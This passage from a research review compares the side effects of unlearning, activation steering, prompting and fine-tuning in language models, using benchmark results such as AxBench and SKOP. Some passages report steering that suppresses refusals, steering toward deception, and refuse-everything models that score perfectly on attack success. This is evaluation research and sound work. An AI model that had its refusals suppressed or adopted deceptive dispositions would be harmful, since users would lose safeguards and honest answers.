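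Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, found an even sharper contrast in open-ended answers. They tested a model whose MMLU accuracy had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4% after unlearning hazardous biology. They wrote harmless questions around keywords from the unlearned texts and had a judge model score the answers from 1 to 10. The unlearned model scored 1 on 45.7% of these questions, while the original model never did. For example, the unlearned model couldn't coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

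They also trained a second model to search for harmless questions that the unlearned model would fail. On the resulting set, 98.7% of answers got the lowest score. This shows that a model can do well on standard benchmarks and still have many serious gaps. Because the search kept questions that produced bad answers, the figure isn't an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use.

Overall scores can hide damage because they average over many categories. In *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with ones retrained from scratch without the deleted images. They deleted half the training images of couches from a dataset with 100 categories. One method, Influence Unlearning, came within 0.6 points of the retrained model's overall test accuracy but was 17.6 points worse on couches. Each category is 1% of the test, so that loss lowers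 the overall score by less than 0.2 points. A 30-point loss in one of MMLU's 57 subjects would lower an equally weighted average by about half a point.

Dolgova and Stich also derived the effect of distance in a simple linear model. When gradient ascent removes one example, the extra squared error on another example is proportional to the square of the dot product between their representations. If all representations have equal length, an example with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to the removed one gets 16 times as much extra error as one with a similarity of 0.2.

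### Predicting which knowledge is at risk

If damage depends on distance, a developer should be able to estimate it before unlearning anything. Su and colleagues tried to predict

ln(perplexity ratio on the test passages) / ln(perplexity ratio on the forget set),

where each perplexity ratio is the value after unlearning divided by the value before. A result of 0 means that the test passages were unharmed, and 1 means that they suffered as much as the target. With the average ratios for Llama under gradient ascent, it is about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects.

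The predictors used 80 features of the forgotten passages and the test passages, including their length, vocabulary and embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). The strongest feature was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which had a coefficient of −0.077 in a linear model. Damage was smaller when the sets were farther apart. Among features of the forgotten passages alone, their similarity to one another had the largest coefficient, 0.061.

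The best of three prediction methods explained 58% to 89% of the variation on a subject left out of training, depending on the model and algorithm. The reported rank correlations are harder to interpret because, for one algorithm, they are 0.86 to 0.90 on both models in one analysis but 0.59 on Llama in another that used the same kind of test. The predictor had to learn from 90 completed unlearning runs for each combination of model and algorithm, so it saves work only for someone who will unlearn many things from the same model.

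Texts similar to the target are probably at risk because the model uses the same internal structure for both. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested this by training six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, separating biology from everything else to a different degree in each, and then making each model forget biology. At the same level of forgetting, the most separated models suffered about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge under two unlearning methods. Under a third method, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the error ranges overlapped. The special training may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, the results suggest that removing the same knowledge can cause different damage in different models, so a limit that was safe for one model needs fresh tests on another.

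### The blind spots of common tests

In *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026), moderate steering toward formal language lowered perplexity on the steered model's own output to 0.72 times its unsteered value. Stronger steering made the model repeat the word "singular" over and over, yet perplexity was only 1.15 times the unsteered value. Among the sample texts in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), one that repeated itself and one written in very simple language had the lowest perplexity, while a well-formed text that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

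Using fixed text by other people avoids this problem, but a single average still can't show which ability suffered. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) examined how language models compressed to save memory performed on financial tasks. Perplexity on Wikipedia text ranked the compression methods correctly for classification but not for questions involving numbers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that, for a broad class of transformers, if a model predicts any sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence with very low perplexity that it predicts wrongly. The proof doesn't show how common such failures are.

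Multiple-choice accuracy can detect severe damage, as it did with run-time steering in Chen and Arditi's experiments. But choosing a letter is easier than writing an answer, and Ko and colleagues warn that such tests can overstate how much ability remains. One of their models scored 53.6% on MMLU after unlearning, compared with 53.5% before, but 31.7% of its answers to neighboring questions got the lowest score.

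A coherence judge catches broken writing that multiple-choice questions may miss. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama at run time, coherence fell to 40% at a coefficient of 3. But the judge is instructed to assess only whether a response is well formed and suits the question, regardless of the values it expresses, so a fluent answer to a dangerous request can score well.

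Safety benchmarks cover only certain kinds of attack, which is one reason the audit's results differed. A model that refuses everything also gets a perfect score on attack success rate. Siu and colleagues didn't test steering toward refusal because earlier work had found that it makes models refuse all prompts. Tang and colleagues used only the unsafe requests from XSTest, so they couldn't tell whether the hallucination vector also made models refuse harmless ones.

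### A minimal set of checks

No single test would have revealed all of this damage. The smallest set that covers the failures in these studies has five parts.

| Check | Damage it should reveal |
|---|---|
| Loss on fixed text, reported by subject | Broad loss of knowledge or language ability |
| Open-ended questions close to the target, judged for correctness and coherence | Local loss of knowledge, repetition and broken writing |
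| At least two safety benchmarks with different attacks, plus harmless requests that sound dangerous | Weaker refusals or excessive ones |
| A sample of social, moral and political questions | Shifts in judgment or in how the model treats users |
| For training, a test of what the model was meant to learn | Blocked learning |

Questions close to the target matter most for edits and unlearning. Like locality scores, they show whether the change affected more than its target. Developers can choose them by embedding distance before the intervention. The original and modified models should both answer them, so that developers can compare the answers question by question. Suppose that on 400 questions, 10% of answers change from right to wrong and 5% change from wrong to right. The net loss is 5 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

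At least some of the test questions should not be used to choose the limit. Most of the coefficients that Raj selected to keep the loss to at most one point caused a larger loss on new questions. For training methods, repeating the final run with a different random seed would also show how much of a change is due to chance, which the audit of preventative steering couldn't establish.

Training on the kinds of questions that reveal damage can also help prevent it. Xu and colleagues trained more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set. This raised the neighboring-knowledge score by about 6 points with each of two reinforcement learning algorithms and left forgetting almost unchanged. But protecting the questions a model has already failed doesn't rule out other failures. Three times, Ko and colleagues added failed questions to the protected data, repeated the unlearning and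 searched for new failures. Each time, at least 87% of the answers to the newly found questions got the lowest score.

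## Which method changes behavior most for the same damage

On current evidence, a well-written prompt does the least damage for a moderate change in behavior. Trained steering methods can change behavior more, but they also do more damage. Studies disagree on whether fine-tuning beats steering, partly because researchers have tuned one more carefully than the other.

### What a fair comparison needs

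A fair comparison runs every method at several strengths, uses the same damage tests for each, and compares results at equal gain or equal damage, as Raj did for steering with caps on benchmark loss. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compares activation steering with a method that controls the model's writing by predicting its future behavior. The two methods changed an 8-billion-parameter model's behavior by similar amounts when steering was limited to strengths that degraded the output by less than 10%.

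Prompts and fine-tuned models are usually tested at only one strength, so each gives a single point on a plot of behavior change against damage, whereas varying the steering strength gives a curve. Experimenters could get more points by prompting for "a little" or "a lot" of the behavior, or by scaling a LoRA adapter after training, but the large benchmarks haven't done this.

### AxBench and its combined score

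*AxBench* tested steering, prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of a judge model's ratings for concept, relevance and fluency. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on half of the instructions and tested the best one on the other half. The table averages the scores for the two layers they steered in each model.

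| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

LoReFT trains a low-rank adjustment to the activations, and ReFT-r1 trains a single steering vector that can also detect the concept. Only prompting improved much on the larger model, probably because that model follows instructions better.

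The overall score combines gain and damage, so it can't show which method does less damage at equal gain. A response scores 1.5 whether it fully expresses the concept in awkward prose or only hints at it in perfect prose. The score also doesn't measure mathematics, factual knowledge or safety. A separate plot of concept expression against relevance at every strength comes closer to comparing damage at equal gain. Among the steering methods, ReFT-r1 expressed the concept most strongly at any given level of relevance.

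### Adding more damage tests

Yang and colleagues used the same Gemma models and the same kind of concepts, but measured eleven kinds of damage. The table below covers 50 concepts on the smaller model, with each adjustable method set to the strength that worked best overall. Gains and losses are in points on the 0-to-2 scales. The last column gives the share of the improvement in overall score that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

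| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 98% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 57% |
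| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

RePS, a vector trained on preference data, raised the concept score about as much as the tailored prompt did but lost over four times as much relevance. FLAS, which uses a trained network to move activations in several small steps, raised the score about as much as LoRA did but lost more than twice as much relevance.

The wording of the prompt matters too. LoRA and the fixed template lost the same amount of relevance, but LoRA gained 0.31 points more. A developer who compared LoRA only with the template could reasonably conclude that fine-tuning beats prompting.

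No steering method, at any tested strength, made the model express the concept more than the tailored prompt did while doing less damage on average across all eleven kinds. That average weighted each kind equally, so Yang and colleagues also tried a million random sets of weights. The result held for 99.8% of them on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When they drew weights that mostly favored a few kinds of damage, it held for 89% and 92%.

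The prompt isn't better for every purpose. A-PSR, a trained method that varies how hard it pushes from token to token, changed behavior more than the prompt did. Its average damage was 11% to 12% of each measure's range, and the experiment didn't test a stronger prompt for comparison.

The two benchmarks also classify methods differently. *AxBench* counts LoReFT as fine-tuning, while Yang and colleagues count it as steering, so the claim that fine-tuning beats steering depends partly on how LoReFT is classified.

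### Results that vary by behavior

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared prompting and steering on 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behavior.

| Kind of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
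| Characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Average coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance was 44.0 with steering and around 80 with prompting.

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply the facts needed to imitate a particular person. Their results fit this explanation, but they steered only one layer and built each vector from ten contrasting prompts. In a separate test on a vegan character, vectors built from more examples tolerated higher coefficients. Steering also performed poorly on writing in capital letters, which requires no biographical knowledge.

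The coherence gap is harder to interpret. The average covers all trials, and the experiments used coefficients from 1 to 20. Coherence was close to zero at the top of that range. If the average includes those runs, it exaggerates the damage at a sensible coefficient. It also isn't broken down by behavior, so it doesn't show how much coherence fell when the personality results were strong. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but give no results for it.

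### A prompt that changed little

Without a strength sweep, a method can look safe because it barely changes the target behavior. Sprejer and colleagues also ran their exam-question comparison of Auto Steer and prompting on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and tried combining the two methods. Behavior and coherence scores go up to 5.

| Method | Behavior, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behavior, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
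|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Prompting preserved accuracy but raised the behavior score by only 0.20 points on the smaller model and 0.02 on the larger. Auto Steer raised it by 0.56 on the smaller model and 0.48 on the larger. Some styles, such as professional and technical, already scored around 4 or higher without a prompt asking for them, which left little room for prompting to raise their scores. Steering did the most damage for styles that don't suit exam questions. When Sprejer and colleagues steered the smaller model to be humorous, for example, its accuracy fell to 32%.

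The tests covered only the vendor's recommended strength. On the smaller model, adding a prompt to Auto Steer improved all three scores over Auto Steer alone. A prompt combined with weaker steering might therefore work better than the default.

### Protecting what the model attends to

Some of steering's damage may come from misdirected attention, which better vectors could avoid. In each attention head, the current token has a query vector, and every token it can attend to has a key vector. The dot product of the query and a key gives that token's attention score, and softmax turns the scores into shares of attention. Adding λr to the query, where r is the steering vector and λ its coefficient, changes each token's score in proportion to λr·k, where k is that token's key. Only the differences between scores affect the shares, as with next-token probabilities.

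*Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) divides the tokens into a small focus set that gets 80% of a head's attention and a tail that gets the rest. Its method, SKOP, finds the directions in which the keys of focus tokens differ most from those of tail tokens on ordinary tasks, then removes those directions from the steering vector. It does this only in the 20% of heads most likely to shift attention from the focus set to the tail. Steering can still move attention within either set.

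Suppose two focus tokens have keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), an irrelevant token has the key (0, 0), and the query is (1, 0). Ignoring a constant scale factor, the scores are 3, 3 and 0, so the irrelevant token gets 2% of the attention. Adding a steering vector of (−1, 1) to the query changes the scores to 1, −1 and 0, and the irrelevant token's share rises to 24%. The focus keys differ from the irrelevant key mainly in their first number, so SKOP would set the vector's first number to zero, leaving (0, 1). The scores are then 4, 2 and 0. The irrelevant token's share stays at about 2%, while most of the remaining attention moves to the first focus token.

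The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B. The truthfulness score is higher when answers are both true and informative. The last column gives each method's average accuracy across four steering targets and four tests, which cover instruction following, science, common sense and mathematics.

| Method | Truthfulness | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 46.1 | 59.6 |
| LoRA | 55.4 | 34.2 |
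| Query steering | 66.1 | 26.6 |
| Query steering with SKOP | 65.9 | 55.5 |
| SADI, which adapts to each input | 75.9 | 45.4 |
| Comm Steer, which steers the attention input | 81.6 | 16.9 |

SKOP didn't produce the largest gain, but it kept nearly all of query steering's gain and avoided most of its damage. With ordinary query steering, the model sometimes claimed that a math problem didn't give a price when it did. Luo and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximize the steering score without considering damage, so SADI or Comm Steer might have compared better at lower strengths.

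A control experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers shortened the vectors in the high-risk heads to the same length as SKOP's without changing their direction. Truthfulness was 64.5 with the shortened vectors and 64.1 with SKOP, but average accuracy on common sense and mathematics was only 36.4% with the shortened vectors, compared with 62.6% with SKOP. Removing the harmful directions therefore preserved far more ability than shortening the vectors to the same length.

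SKOP's advantage over ordinary query steering also depends on the length of the text. In one test, the model was steered to put its answers in quotation marks while it looked up a detail in a passage. At 2,000 tokens, the two methods performed almost identically. At 16,000 tokens, the model found the detail 88% of the time and used quotation marks 72% of the time with SKOP, compared with 73% and 36% with ordinary query steering.

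### The comparison with LoRA

Luo and colleagues also varied the number of TruthfulQA examples used to build the steering vector or train LoRA. SKOP scored higher than LoRA on truthfulness at every size. LoRA's average score on other abilities fell steadily as the training set grew, while SKOP's stayed stable.

This is good evidence against that LoRA setup, but the experiment tested only one, with rank 16, an α of 32, and adapters on the query and key matrices. The researchers present it as a reference point rather than a full comparison with fine-tuning. In the main results, LoRA cut accuracy on school mathematics from 75% to 29%, so a lower learning rate, fewer training steps or a scaled-down adapter might have done much better. Yang and colleagues found that LoRA had a better trade-off than several trained steering methods, so the ranking differs between studies. Neither study varied the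 strength of the trained adapter, and the SKOP study had no prompting baseline.

### Comparing steering methods with one another

Siu and colleagues also ranked the five steering methods in the SteeringSafety (or SteeringControl) benchmark by dividing each method's effectiveness by the typical size of its side effects. They define effectiveness as the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closes. Raising a score from 60% to 80% closes half the gap, so its effectiveness is 0.5.

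For suppressing refusals, ACE had the best ratio on all three models, between 6.0 and 9.7. It replaces the activations' component along the refusal direction with a typical value. For reducing hallucination, a different method did best on each model, and no ratio exceeded 1.8. The ranking of methods was more stable across three sizes of Qwen model than across model families.

The ratio tends to be higher for weak interventions. Suppose a coefficient of α produces a gain of 10α and damage of 2α², so the ratio is 5/α. The ratio is then 50 at a coefficient of 0.1 and 2 at a coefficient of 2.5, where the gain minus the damage is greatest. This may be why LAT, which adds vectors at several layers, had ratios above 7 for reducing bias on two models even though every method closed less than 20% of the gap.

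Comparing gated and ungated steering is closer to a matched test. For refusals, steering only the inputs that a gate selected was about as effective as steering without a KL limit, and had much smaller side effects. The gate worked poorly for bias because it couldn't reliably distinguish the relevant questions from ordinary requests. The benchmark doesn't include prompting or fine-tuning, so it can't show whether either would do better.

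### The case for better-trained steering

Defenders of steering argue that many of these comparisons use crude vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes every token equally. They trained small functions on successful responses to prompts to predict how hard to push each token. Their A-PSR method applies these functions at every layer.

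Their best versions compared favorably with prompting on AxBench and on adopting personas, and their advantage over other steering methods was clearest when high coherence was required. This supports the claim that better training narrows the gap. But in wider tests by Yang and colleagues, A-PSR produced a larger gain than prompting but also did more damage, so the benchmark advantage doesn't carry over to comparisons at equal damage. A-PSR also needed more training data than a plain difference of means to approach its full effect.

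Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, brought sparse autoencoders close to LoRA's score on AxBench by using labeled examples to choose and name the features. The low scores in the original benchmark therefore came at least partly from poorly chosen or badly labeled features.

*One Token Can Be Enough* compares full trade-off curves on four models and five tasks. Steering briefly, sometimes for a single token, often preserved more ability than steering continuously at a similar level of control. The curves for brief steering were also competitive with those for prompting.

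### Which results hold up

The most consistent finding is that a good prompt beats simple steering vectors. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (2025) reports the same result on a different task, in which models judged whether things were similar in kind or in size. Prompting was generally the most accurate method and brought the models' internal representations closest to human judgments.

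The evidence that training improves steering is more mixed. Yang and colleagues found that trained steering methods generally had better trade-offs than untrained ones. On AxBench, though, ReFT-r1 was the only trained steering vector to beat a difference of means, and two others scored well below the difference of means. Both benchmarks use the same two Gemma models and draw their concepts from the same source, so their results are not fully independent. Their judge scores are also noisy. In a small check for AxBench, the judge's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.58, about as strongly as people's ratings correlated with each other.

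How steering compares with prompting seems to depend on the behavior, though the reason is uncertain. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that steering works less well as the target becomes more specific, which fits steering's poor results on public figures. The two methods perform more similarly on personality traits, but without coherence scores for those traits, it isn't clear which does less damage.

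The size of the reported losses depends much more on the chosen strength. Steering at a different strength could change both the 20-point accuracy loss under Auto Steer and the average coherence of 49.3. It is also unclear whether LoRA or steering changes behavior more for the same damage. Finding out would require sweeping learning rates and adapter strengths as well as steering coefficients.
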